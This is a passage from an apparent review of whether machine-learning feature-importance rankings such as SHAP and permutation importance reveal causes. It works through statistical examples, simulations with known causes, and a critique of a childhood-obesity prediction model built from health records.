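A ranking that cannot identify causes might still identify associations, depending on which score the researcher used and which type of association the reader has in mind. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two main types. A feature has an unconditional association with the outcome if knowing it alone helps to predict the outcome, and a conditional association if knowing it improves the prediction once the other features are known. A doctor choosing blood tests might use the first to learn which markers go with a disease, and the second to learn which tests she could drop.

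Unconditional and conditional association don't imply each other. A second, noisier measurement of the same marker can be associated with the disease but add nothing to the first. Now suppose that a disease strikes people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and that each variant occurs independently in half the population. Half of the people with the first variant fall ill, and so do half of those without it, so that variant alone doesn't help predict the disease. The two together predict it perfectly. Each variant is also a cause of the disease, so a feature can have an effect without an unconditional association.

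Ewald and colleagues work out what a non-zero score implies for each of the main methods. These include permutation importance, leave-one-covariate-out, and a version of permutation importance that shuffles a feature only among patients who are alike on all the other features. Leave-one-covariate-in compares a model that uses one feature with a model that uses none. Conditional SAGE values use Shapley's formula to divide the model's accuracy among the features, filling in absent features from similar patients.

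| A non-zero score from | implies an association | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | on its own | the feature is independent of the others among patients with the same outcome |
| Leave-one-covariate-in | on its own | the model is the best possible |
| Conditional permutation | given all other features | (no condition) |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | given all other features | both models are the best possible |
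| Conditional SAGE value | given at least one set of other features, which may be empty | the model is the best possible |

These conditions are hard to meet. Ewald and colleagues say that it is virtually impossible to be certain of having the best possible model, and the features in a health record are rarely independent of one another among patients with the same outcome. The table omits mean absolute SHAP because it is calculated without the true outcomes, so nothing can be concluded about them from it alone.

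Permutation importance, probably the most intuitive of these scores, can be large for a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove it with a small example. The outcome Y and the feature X₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A second feature, X₂, is an exact copy of X₁. The model is

f(X) = X₁ − X₂

Since the two features are equal, the model always predicts 0. This is the best available prediction, because neither feature carries any information about Y. Its expected squared error is Var(Y) = 1. Shuffling X₁ breaks the match with its copy, and the model now predicts the difference between two unrelated numbers. The error becomes

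Var(Y − X̃₁ + X₂) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

where X̃₁ is the shuffled feature. The permutation importance of X₁ is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, although X₁ is useless.

Similar terms appear in fitted models. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model that explained 99.7% of the variation in new data. Two of its features were near copies of each other and had no connection with the outcome. Their coefficients were 0.36 and −0.36, so their contributions to the prediction cancelled out. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation, so permutation importance rated both as relevant. Permutation importance also missed a feature that affected the outcome through another feature, presumably because the model relied mostly on the second one.

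A feature associated with the outcome can also score zero because the model failed to learn the association. With a numerical outcome, even the best model under squared error does not use a feature that affects only how widely the outcome varies, not its average.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP values

SHAP software fills in a patient's absent features either from all patients, which gives the marginal version, or only from patients who match on the known features, which gives the conditional one. Let S be the set of known features, x_S this patient's values for them, and X_R the remaining features. The two versions are:

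marginal: fₓ(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: fₓ(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

They agree when the features are independent, and otherwise they can produce quite different rankings from one model.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs and uses only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Half of the patients have both features and half have neither. For a patient with both, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

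Under the conditional version, learning X₂ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because every patient with X₂ also has X₁. Learning X₁ afterwards adds nothing. When X₁ comes first, it gets the whole 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores X₂. Under the marginal version, the software fills in X₁ from all patients regardless of X₂, so learning X₂ changes nothing in either order, and X₁ gets 0.5 while X₂ gets zero.

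Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is correct. Their argument is causal in a narrow sense, because they distinguish a patient's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The numbers cause the output because the program computes it from them alone. Changing one entry leaves the others as they were, so the expected output after the change is the marginal average. Computing this average doesn't require knowing how diabetes, insulin and kidneys affect one another, so the result gives no information about those effects. Janzing and colleagues state that the output in their analysis is a property of the system and not of the outside world.

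Janzing and colleagues also compared both versions on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. The marginal version came closer to this share. But for a linear model, the marginal formula reduces to that same definition, so the experiment mostly measures how far the conditional version departs from the marginal one.

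Chen and colleagues ran a more informative test. They trained a model on loan data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and then set the features to their average values one at a time in that order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. A rejected applicant would want this from an explanation of the model, but it doesn't show that the changes would make the applicant any more likely to repay.

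### The case for the conditional version

The marginal version evaluates the model on patients who could not exist. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) mentions patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic, and patients whose minimum oxygen level is above their average. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

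*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model could match the truth for every real patient and still have drastically different SHAP values from the truth, because it behaves differently on impossible inputs. A dishonest developer could exploit this. The same paper describes models whose predictions for real people depend solely on a sensitive feature such as race, but which someone has altered on unrealistic inputs until that feature's marginal SHAP value is zero. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) also finds that marginal explanations can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features.

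The conditional version avoids impossible patients, but it can credit features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues show this with US survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size, but not BMI, to predict death within five years. The marginal version gave BMI a value of zero for everyone. The conditional version gave BMI a share because it is correlated with features in the model, and lowered the other features' shares to compensate.

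Whether a method should give importance to features the model doesn't use depends on the question. Mase and colleagues consider it desirable when the question is about fairness. An algorithm that scores criminal defendants without using race may still depend on race through features correlated with it, and a method that always gives unused features zero importance would never reveal this. Mase and colleagues' own method, cohort Shapley, averages the model's predictions over real people only. It starts with everyone and narrows the group to those who resemble the person in question on one feature after another.

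Chen and colleagues make another case for the conditional version, and this one bears more directly on causes. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up those 40 and some noise. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. At every point in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking did. A different algorithm, which spreads weight over correlated genes, worked about as well with marginal SHAP values. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values had taken six hours.

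This result holds when the data include every possible cause and the outcome cannot affect any of them, conditions that health records do not meet. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) discusses a chain in which a gene makes people more likely to smoke, smoking causes lung cancer, and the cancer causes chest pain. If a model predicts cancer from smoking alone, the marginal version gives the gene no credit, although changing the gene would change the risk. The conditional version gives credit to the gene, but also to chest pain, because chest pain is more common among smokers. Basu's own proposal follows the causal chain, so the researcher must know the chain beforehand.

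### The Table 2 fallacy

A version of this problem arose in ordinary regression long before SHAP. In many medical papers, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists the estimated effect of the main exposure alongside those of the other variables in the regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting all these estimates in the same way.

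Their example concerns HIV infection and the risk of stroke within ten years. Age affects smoking, HIV infection and stroke. Smoking affects HIV infection and stroke, and HIV infection affects stroke. To estimate the effect of HIV, the researcher adjusts for the two common causes:

log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ HIV + β₂ smoking + β₃ age

If the diagram is right and the model fits, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on stroke, by every route. β₂ is only the direct effect of smoking, because holding HIV status fixed removes any effect smoking has through HIV. β₃ leaves out the effects of age that run through smoking and through HIV.

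Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking directly adds 3 percentage points to the risk of stroke and raises the chance of HIV infection by 10 points, and that HIV adds 20 points to the risk of stroke. The total effect of smoking is 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 5 points. The regression coefficient is 3 points, which is correct for the direct effect but understates the total effect.

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient, β₁, is still correct, because adjusting for smoking also keeps the unmeasured factor from biasing it. But in the same regression, the smoking coefficient, β₂, is now wrong even as a direct effect, because the unmeasured factor confounds smoking. The age coefficient, β₃, is also wrong, because smoking is now a collider between age and the unmeasured factor, so adjusting for smoking creates a false association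 between the two.

The estimates in one table can all be valid and still not be comparable, because they answer different questions. The fallacy does not affect the estimate for the main exposure, provided that the researcher chose the other variables to adjust that estimate. A feature-importance ranking usually has no main exposure. Researchers choose every feature for its predictive value, so there may be no row that is properly adjusted. The fallacy persists even in epidemiology. *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) found it still common five years later and used pre-eclampsia and preterm birth to illustrate the possible misreadings.

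### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) addresses what SHAP values can reveal about the model itself, a step before any inference about causes. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, and linearity means that a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each. For any moderately flexible family of models, such as neural networks, the paper proves that using these shares to infer how a model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

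In a simplified example, patients are spread equally over four levels of systolic blood pressure, and two models use that measurement as their only input.

| Systolic pressure | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under model A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Risk under model B | 5% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

Both models have an average risk of 15%, and both predict a 20% risk for a patient with a blood pressure of 160. That patient's SHAP value for blood pressure is therefore +5 points under either model. Changing the entered blood pressure to 140 lowers the predicted risk to 10% under model A but raises it to 25% under model B. A reader could not tell from the +5 alone which would happen. The mean absolute SHAP value is 7.5 points in both models, so a population-level ranking would not distinguish them either.

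The theorem shows that the inference can fail, not that it fails for every model. The inference works for linear models, because their predictions can't change direction as blood pressure goes from 140 to 160, and the SHAP value of a patient whose blood pressure isn't average determines the slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. This claim is broader than the one about guessing a model's behaviour. The theorem is also about models rather than disease. Anyone who has the model can rerun it with a blood pressure of 140 to see how the prediction changes, but that doesn't show what a blood pressure tablet would do.

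### When an importance score would match an effect

There are conditions under which a model does yield a causal effect, and Zhao and Hastie found them in a familiar graph. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when the analyst sets one feature to a value x for every patient and leaves the other features, X_R, alone:

partial dependence at x = E[f(x, X_R)]

Epidemiologists use the same formula, under the name back-door adjustment, to estimate the average outcome if everyone's value of the feature were set to x. The plot is then a causal estimate, as long as f predicts well and the other features meet the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that none of the other features is an effect of the plotted feature, and that together they block every path that runs from the plotted feature back through a common cause to the outcome.

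Whether a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect depends on assumptions that must be judged from knowledge about the world. Zhao and Hastie use the plot to study air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They had to assume that pollution does not affect any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those features account for all confounding. Prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it passed a certain level, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or a remaining confounder caused the drop.

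For one feature, the conditions come to this:

- Neither the outcome nor its early stage affects the feature.
- The model includes enough of the common causes of the feature and the outcome to remove confounding.
- The model includes nothing that the feature affects, or else the result is at best a direct effect.
- The way patients entered the data did not create a false association.
- The model is accurate for the combinations of values that the calculation uses.
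- Changing the feature is something that could happen. Mase and colleagues recall the maxim "no causation without manipulation", which makes the effect of age hard even to define.

Even if the coefficients in the obesity formula were effects, the mean absolute SHAP scores would not directly give their sizes, because each score also depends on how common the feature is. To recover an effect, a reader would have to divide the score by 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of children with the feature. This gives 0.096 / 0.32 = 0.30 for early BMI and 0.0196 / 0.0392 = 0.50 for the rare genetic condition.

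For the whole list to rank total effects, the conditions must hold for every feature at the same time. In particular, no feature in the model may affect another. Ordinary clinical models fail this condition. For example, age affects blood pressure, and maternal obesity probably affects a child's early BMI. Randomly assigning one feature doesn't make the whole ranking causal. If a trial assigned insulin at random and researchers trained a risk model on the results, using other features measured before assignment, the insulin entry could have a causal interpretation. The entries for blood pressure and haemoglobin still could not, because the trial didn't assign them at random.

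## Simulations in which the true causes are known

Nobody knows the true effect of every feature in a set of patient records, so researchers cannot check whether a ranking from those records is right. In a simulation they can, because they write the rules that generate the data. For example, they might decide that smoking raises blood pressure by a certain amount and that insulin has no effect on the kidneys. A computer then uses these rules to generate records for thousands of artificial patients. The researchers train a risk model on these records as they would on real ones and compare its ranking with the rules.

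### Kidney disease in simulated hospital patients

Carriero and colleagues wrote rules in which kidney disease has three direct causes: hypertension, age and diabetes. Smoking causes the disease only by causing hypertension. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. Old age and kidney disease both put people in hospital. The researchers then limited the data as might happen in a real study, keeping only hospital patients and giving the model each patient's smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription, but not diabetes.

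An XGBoost model trained on 20,000 of these patients had an AUC of 0.80 when tested on another 100,000, and its predicted risks agreed well with the observed rates, so it was a good model by the usual standards. Insulin ranked first by SHAP and smoking last, and older age lowered the predicted risk. The ranking is wrong about three of its four features if it is read as a list of causes.

Insulin ranked first because it was the best available sign of diabetes, the hidden confounder. If the data included diabetes, the algorithm could compare diabetics who take insulin with diabetics who don't, and Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would stop being an important predictor.

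Smoking ranked last because the model also included hypertension, which mediates the effect of smoking on kidney disease. Persuading people not to smoke would still prevent kidney disease in the simulation, but a health service that used the ranking to set its prevention priorities would address smoking last.

The result for age comes from sampling only hospital patients. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of younger people and 20% of older people have kidney disease. Half of the younger people with the disease are in hospital, compared with 5% of those without it. Older people go into hospital for many other reasons, so 60% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it are in hospital. Out of 1,000 younger people, 50 with the disease and 45 without it are in hospital. Out of 1,000 older people, 120 with the disease and 320 without it are in hospital. Kidney disease therefore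 affects 53% of the younger inpatients and only 27% of the older ones, although old age doubles the risk in the population.

The reversed sign accurately describes these inpatients and helps to predict disease among them. Carriero and colleagues therefore warn that a surprising direction does not necessarily mean that a model predicts badly. The same model would probably do worse in general practice, where most patients have not come from a hospital ward. Because the researchers built all three problems into the rules, their simulation cannot show how often such problems occur. It does show that they can occur despite a large sample, good discrimination and good calibration.

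### Test results that reverse a risk factor

Adding a test result to a model can have the same effect as selecting patients. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients whose blood glucose depends on diabetes and on how much carbohydrate they ate at breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

In a simulation by Martin and Haufe, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 and is unrelated to diabetes. When they calculated Shapley values for predicting diabetes from carbohydrate intake and a glucose reading, a high intake appeared to lower the risk, because it accounts for a high reading that would otherwise suggest diabetes. A patient with a reading of 130 has an 87% chance of diabetes if the intake was 40, but only a 1% chance if it was 80. The intake is useful for interpreting the reading, but eating more would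 not protect anyone from diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's other diabetes example uses BMI, blood glucose and average blood sugar, and its mistake is harder to spot than the suggestion that a big breakfast prevents diabetes. In the simulated data, patients with a high BMI have diabetes more often, but their Shapley values for BMI lower the predicted risk. BMI raises glucose in the simulation, so among patients with the same glucose reading, a high BMI explains part of it and leaves less for diabetes to explain. Diagnostic models often combine risk factors with laboratory results that the disease affects, so a true risk factor could get the wrong sign in real data in the same way.

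Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. They measured how one feature's regression coefficient changed when they added a second feature to the regression. The coefficient usually changed considerably when the second feature acted mainly as a collider between the first and the outcome.

### Customer renewals

The best-known simulation of this kind comes from outside medicine. Dillon and colleagues, from Microsoft and the SHAP project, simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. They trained XGBoost on eight features, and the top three by SHAP were discount size, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer had reported. Their published code contains the true effects, so readers can see how each error arises.

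The model's inputs don't include how much each customer needs the product. One extra unit of need, roughly one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of renewal by 3.5, while raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% multiplies them by only 1.2. The simulated sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less, so customers with large discounts renew less often, and the SHAP values show discounts as having a negative effect. The same pattern occurs when doctors prescribe insulin to patients with severe diabetes.

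Bug reports also appear to increase renewals, although encountering a bug lowers the odds of renewal by less than 2% and reporting it has no effect. This happens because customers who need the product most use it more, and so encounter and report more bugs.

In the simulation, advertising has no effect on renewals, but it still ranks near the top with an apparent positive effect. The simulated company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or have had a recent upgrade, both of which do increase renewals. XGBoost's settings favour simpler models, so it tends to use the single advertising column in place of the two real causes. Because the data include both causes and there is no hidden confounder, an analyst could remove this error with double machine learning, a method for estimating one effect at a time.

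The model did recover the effect of the regional economy, which is independent of every other feature and of the customer's need. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon unless the data contain experiments. Simulated medical data can easily lead to the same kind of error. In the lung cancer simulation of *Causal SHAP* (2025), coffee has no effect on risk but is correlated with it because smoking and stress affect both coffee drinking and risk.

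### How often the selected factors are true causes

These examples show that a ranking can fail, but not how many of its entries to expect to be wrong. The closest estimate comes from studies of the "exposome", all the environmental exposures that may affect a person's health. In *A Systematic Comparison of Linear Regression–Based Statistical Methods to Assess Exposome-Health Associations*, Agier, Portengen and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,200 people with 237 exposures, which had nearly the same correlations as those recorded during pregnancy in a Spanish mother-child cohort. They picked up to 25 exposures at random to be the true causes of a numerical health outcome, gave them equal effects, and tested whether six methods could find them. They repeated this 100 times for each number of causes.

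| Method | True causes it selected | Share of its selections that were not causes |
|---|---|---|
| One exposure at a time | 96% | 86% |
| One at a time, then a joint regression on the significant ones | 33% | 58% |
| Elastic net (shrinks weak coefficients to zero) | 66% | 37% |
| Sparse partial least squares (combines exposures into summary variables) | 86% | 52% |
| GUESS (searches for probable combinations of exposures) | 88% | 39% |
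| DSA (adds, removes and swaps exposures) | 73% | 28% |

Testing one exposure at a time found nearly all the causes, but selected about eleven exposures for every true one. Even the most accurate method was wrong about more than a quarter of its selections. When Agier and colleagues halved all the correlations between exposures, the share of false selections fell by 23% on average, and when they doubled them, performance got worse. Most pairs of exposures were only weakly correlated to begin with, but the task was difficult because 78% of the exposures had a correlation above 0.6 with at least one other.

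The false selections from the last four methods were usually closely correlated with a true cause. When Agier and colleagues gave partial credit based on that correlation, the average share of false selections for these methods fell from 39% to 12%. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher looking for a general area to investigate, but less useful to someone choosing what to change, since two exposures can be correlated for reasons unrelated to how either affects health.

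Standard corrections for testing many factors don't remove false leads caused by correlated exposures. Slama, Siroux and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance and challenges of exposome studies for environmental health research*, explain that these corrections assume each individual test is unbiased. An exposure correlated with a true cause really is associated with the outcome, so it passes the test, and passes more easily in a larger sample. Separating the two exposures requires a model that includes both, which needs more people. Slama and colleagues give the multiplier as 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the proportion of variation in one exposure that the others explain. For two air pollutants with an R² of 0.9, the study must be ten times larger. They conclude that exposome studies with fewer than tens of thousands of people may be severely underpowered.

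Agier and colleagues' simulation was favourable in most other respects. The data included every true cause, with no hidden confounders or measurement error, and every effect was linear. However, they tested which factors a regression method selected, not the order of a SHAP ranking. Treating the top ten features of a SHAP plot as causes is a similar selection, but its error rate could be higher or lower.

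*An Investigation of the Significance of Residual Confounding Effect* simulates disease under different rules, in which a disease occurs when a complete set of contributing causes is present. Exposures with no causal role were significantly associated with the outcome in more than 70% of situations, even though the analysis adjusted for every confounder. Presumably this happened because the regression did not match the way the causes combined.

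### Correlated features and the choice of algorithm

Algorithms trained on the same data can divide credit differently between two correlated features. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated 1,000 records in which one feature had an effect of 1.0 and another had no effect but a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They measured the effect each model learned as the average slope of its predictions. Random forests shifted the most credit to the feature with no effect, because they consider only some features at each split and use that feature as a substitute when the real cause is unavailable. Elastic net and boosted trees shifted less. A neural network was nearly unbiased, but only without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

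In simulations with 100 features and only 50, 100 or 600 records, all the machine-learning methods underestimated the real effect, and the bias grew as the number of records fell. Random forests were the most biased.

Permutation importance adds a further distortion when features are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found, in a simulation with ten features and 2,000 records, that when two features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks often ranked them above a feature with a larger true coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* also found that correlated features received extra importance, but only when some features were associated with the outcome. The paper leaves open whether to call this a bias. In genetics, high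 scores for a cluster of neighbouring markers may help researchers locate the variant responsible.

### Good predictions from the wrong features

Choosing the model that predicts best would not fix these errors. Pichler and Hartig simulated an observational study of lung cancer with three recorded features: smoking, diet and lung volume. Hidden financial constraints made smoking and diet correlated, and lung volume was a collider, so including it biased the estimated effect of smoking. Models with all three features predicted slightly better in a second observational study. They then simulated a trial in which participants received financial support and treatment for their lung volume, which broke the old correlations. Models with only smoking and diet predicted better in the trial, so a researcher who had only observational data would have chosen the wrong set of features.

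In another simulation, run 10,000 times for the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022), only the model with the correct causal structure had the correct effects, but it had the largest prediction error of the models compared.

Pichler and Hartig are more optimistic than most of this literature. When they chose the features from a known causal diagram, neural networks and boosted trees estimated the effects with little bias, and tuning a model for prediction rather than estimation made only a modest difference. They argue that the gap between predicting and explaining is therefore smaller than people assume. But their results depend largely on having the diagram, and published risk models rarely start from one. Carriero and colleagues had six variables besides the outcome and knew every causal link between them. They point out that matching a model's associations to causes becomes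 far harder with hundreds of predictors and an incomplete understanding of the disease.

### How common the problems are in real records

A simulation cannot measure how often real records contain colliders, hidden confounders or interchangeable features, because the researchers decide how many to put in. Martin and Haufe's 3,000 random models sample possible causal structures, not hospital databases. Agier and colleagues came closer to real data by copying the correlations of a real cohort, but they still picked the causes at random and chose their strength.

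Simulations of SHAP with realistic patients are also scarce, as Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022) note in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*. Their simulation, based on the diets and lifestyles of 47,770 Swedish adults, tests the narrower question of whether SHAP can detect that a healthy diet is associated with a larger reduction in mortality among women than among men.

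## Childhood obesity predicted from health records

Simulations show that a ranking can place consequences and proxies above causes, but they don't show what a ranking from real records looks like. Gupta, Phan and colleagues provide a case that readers can follow from the data to the claims in *An Interpretable Prediction Model for Obesity Prediction using EHR Data* (2019). They trained a neural network on the electronic health records (EHR) of Nemours, a group of US children's hospitals and clinics, to predict which children would have obesity. They also published the 20 features they found most important. The final version appeared in a journal as *Obesity Prediction with EHR Data* (2022).

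### From hospital visits to a prediction

The 2019 data covered 68,029 children with at least five years of records and an average of 51 visits each. (The final version has 68,003 children, according to *A Systematic Review on Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Obesity Prevention*.) The researchers excluded children with type 1 diabetes, cancer, sickle cell disease, developmental delay or other complex conditions, and sampled only as many normal-weight children as there were overweight or obese children. The records contained more than 44,000 different diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory measurements, and the researchers kept the 1,737 that were recorded for at least 2% of the children.

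The network uses two years of a child's records to predict the child's BMI one, two or three years later. A child counts as obese if the predicted BMI is above the 95th percentile for age and sex on the US growth charts. The researchers repeated this for 16 starting ages from birth to 15, which gives 48 prediction tasks.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of earlier steps. Each step is a 30-day period, and 25 periods cover the two years. For each period, the input shows which diagnoses, drugs and procedures are in the child's record and the average of each measurement. A separate small network processes sex, race, ethnicity, postcode and insurance.

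For predictions three years ahead, the AUC was 0.80 at age 5, above 0.90 at age 11 and 0.92 at age 18. Accuracy fell as predictions reached further ahead. With records from ages 7 to 9, the AUC was 0.97 for obesity at 10, 0.94 at 11 and 0.93 at 12. One would expect this if the network mostly projects a child's present weight into the near future.

These figures overstate how well the model would work as a screening tool. Using records from the first two years of life, it identified 64% of the children who were obese at age 5, and 54% of the children it flagged were obese. But about a quarter of the children in this sample were obese at 5, compared with 13.9% of American children aged 2 to 5. At the national rate, the same model would be right about only 36% of the children it flagged. Some of the predicted BMI values were also far off. In one task the root mean square error (a kind of average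 that gives large errors extra weight) was 65 BMI points, more than almost any child's actual BMI, although the AUC for that task was 0.97. A few extremely wrong predictions probably explain this, since they would hardly affect the AUC.

### How the ranking is scored

Gupta and colleagues combine two sets of numbers from inside the network. An embedding layer turns each period's entries into a list of numbers, and every feature has its own row of weights in this layer. Later, an attention layer gives each of the 25 periods a set of scores. To score feature i in one period, the researchers multiply the two position by position:

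sᵢ = b ⊙ Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the feature's row of embedding weights, b is the period's attention scores, and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. The researchers do this for the three periods in which the child's attention scores are highest and average the results, then average again over all the children the network predicted to be obese.

In an invented example where the rows have only two positions, allergic urticaria (hives caused by an allergy) has embedding weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and one period has attention scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The products are 0.30 and 0.10, which average 0.20. Because the formula does not include the child's own record, urticaria would score 0.20 both for a child who had hives in that period and for one who never had them, unless the software counted only the features recorded in the period.

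The last period received the most attention in every test child, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that recent conditions and measurements have the most impact. They may be right, but an LSTM's output for the last period also summarises the 24 before it. A high attention score there could reflect something that happened a year earlier, which the ranking would attribute to features from the last month. Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in networks that process hospital notes.

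Averaging only over children whom the network predicted to be obese also removes the comparison group, so a feature that scores highly among these children could score just as highly among everyone else. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted BMI. The network handles sex, race, insurance and postcode separately and gives them no attention scores, so they could not have entered the top 20 however much the predictions depended on them.

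### The published top 20

The table sorts all 20 entries by the most likely reason each one appears. The sorting is a judgement, and several entries could belong in more than one row.

| Likely reason | Entries, with rank |
|---|---|
| Restates the child's weight | BMI percentile (1), obese/non-obese label (2), childhood obesity (4), morbid obesity (5), abnormal weight gain (11), obesity (14) |
| Consequence of obesity | Haemoglobin per red blood cell (8), ratio of LDL to HDL cholesterol (9), fast heart rate (16), carbon dioxide (18), blood pH (19) |
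| Condition from birth that affects growth or BMI | Achondroplasia (7), anomaly of chromosome pair 21 (12) |
| Proxy | Requires vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus (17) |
| Unexplained | Allergic urticaria (3), suspected clinical finding (6), hearing loss (10), red blood cells in body fluid (13), hyperactive behaviour (15), hypoplastic left heart syndrome (20) |

Six entries, including four of the top five, reflect the child's weight. They help prediction because obese children often stay obese, but they are earlier measurements of the outcome, so they cannot explain how the child became obese. Importance is also split among them because they are correlated. The systematic review of obesity models lists the inclusion of correlated features in the scores as a limitation of the study.

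The cholesterol ratio is probably a consequence of obesity, because excess fat tends to disturb blood lipids. Carbon dioxide and blood pH may be consequences too, because severe obesity can make breathing too shallow to clear carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic. But doctors also order these tests for children who are acutely ill, so the two entries could equally be signs of a hospital stay.

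Achondroplasia, an inherited form of dwarfism with short limbs, distorts the outcome measure. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so a child who is 10% shorter at the same weight has a BMI 23% higher. Children with achondroplasia can also have too much body fat, but a chart made for children of average proportions exaggerates it. An anomaly of chromosome pair 21 usually means Down's syndrome, which could be a true cause of obesity, for example by affecting appetite or physical activity, but can't be changed.

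Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes lung infections that are most dangerous to babies born early and to babies with serious heart or lung disease. A record that a child needs protection against RSV is therefore a sign of prematurity or early illness. Delaying the injection would not affect the child's weight. Hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is underdeveloped, is one of the conditions that can lead doctors to order the injection, so the features ranked 17 and 20 may partly describe the same children.

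The presence of such rare conditions is puzzling, because the 2% filter should have removed any code that fewer than about 1,360 children had. Achondroplasia affects roughly one birth in 25,000, so one would expect about three cases among 68,029 children. A children's hospital treats more than its share of rare diseases, but it is very unlikely to see several hundred times the expected number, and the researchers had meant to exclude complex conditions. If only a few children had these codes, the codes' embedding weights were learned from very little data and could be large by chance. A score that accounts for how common a feature is, such as mean absolute SHAP, would have ranked the codes near the bottom.

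Allergic urticaria ranks third, with no obvious explanation. Children with hives may take antihistamines, some of which can increase appetite, or they may see doctors more often. The ranking could also be a chance result of one training run. "Suspected clinical finding", which ranks sixth, is too vague to explain.

### From matching entries to a causal claim

Gupta and colleagues support their ranking by arguing that it agrees with existing medical studies. In the first version of their paper, they discuss 10 of the 20 entries. Half of these are BMI and the obesity codes, which they say they expected. They add that cholesterol and abnormal weight gain are correlated with obesity, and cite a study to support the entry for hyperactive behaviour. They connect red blood cells in body fluid with kidney inflammation, which "could also be a sign for future obesity". For tachycardia, which means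 a fast heart rate, they note only that it is related to a higher heart rate.

A later version cites more papers, on achondroplasia, Down's syndrome, hearing loss, blood counts and the breathing problems of severe obesity. It still does not discuss allergic urticaria, although only BMI and the obese/non-obese label rank above it. The study of hearing loss found an association in adolescents, and the work on breathing describes a complication of obesity. Both are consistent with these features appearing in the list, but neither is evidence that they lead to obesity.

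The researchers warn that their analysis "cannot show any causation", yet they close by describing the top entries as the features that "contribute to childhood obesity most". This could mean that the features contribute most to the *prediction* of obesity, which would be a reliance claim about the model, but a reader who goes straight to the conclusion will more likely take it as a causal claim. Even the reliance claim is uncertain, given the dispute over attention weights.

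### Children who became obese

A model can predict obesity well without predicting any new cases. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are obese now. Three years later, 160 of them are still obese, and 80 of the other 800 have become obese. A model that uses only current obesity would have an AUC of 0.81, because it ranks 160 of the 240 future cases above all 800 children who are not obese now. But it would give those 800 children the same risk, so its AUC among them would be 0.5 and it would not help find the 80 new cases.

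Gupta and colleagues partly address this with a separate ranking for children who became obese, which includes tonsillitis and prematurity. These are more interesting than an obesity code because doctors might learn something from them about children whose weight is not yet a concern.

Tonsillitis could predict obesity for several reasons. Repeated infections can enlarge the tonsils, which can block a child's airway during sleep, and poor sleep may affect appetite and activity. Obesity also makes such blockages more likely, so a child already gaining weight may be more likely to see a doctor about throat and breathing problems. Some children gain weight after having their tonsils removed, so the diagnosis may be a proxy for the operation. The records cannot show which of these explanations apply, but a randomised trial of tonsil surgery, covered in a later section, bears on some of them.

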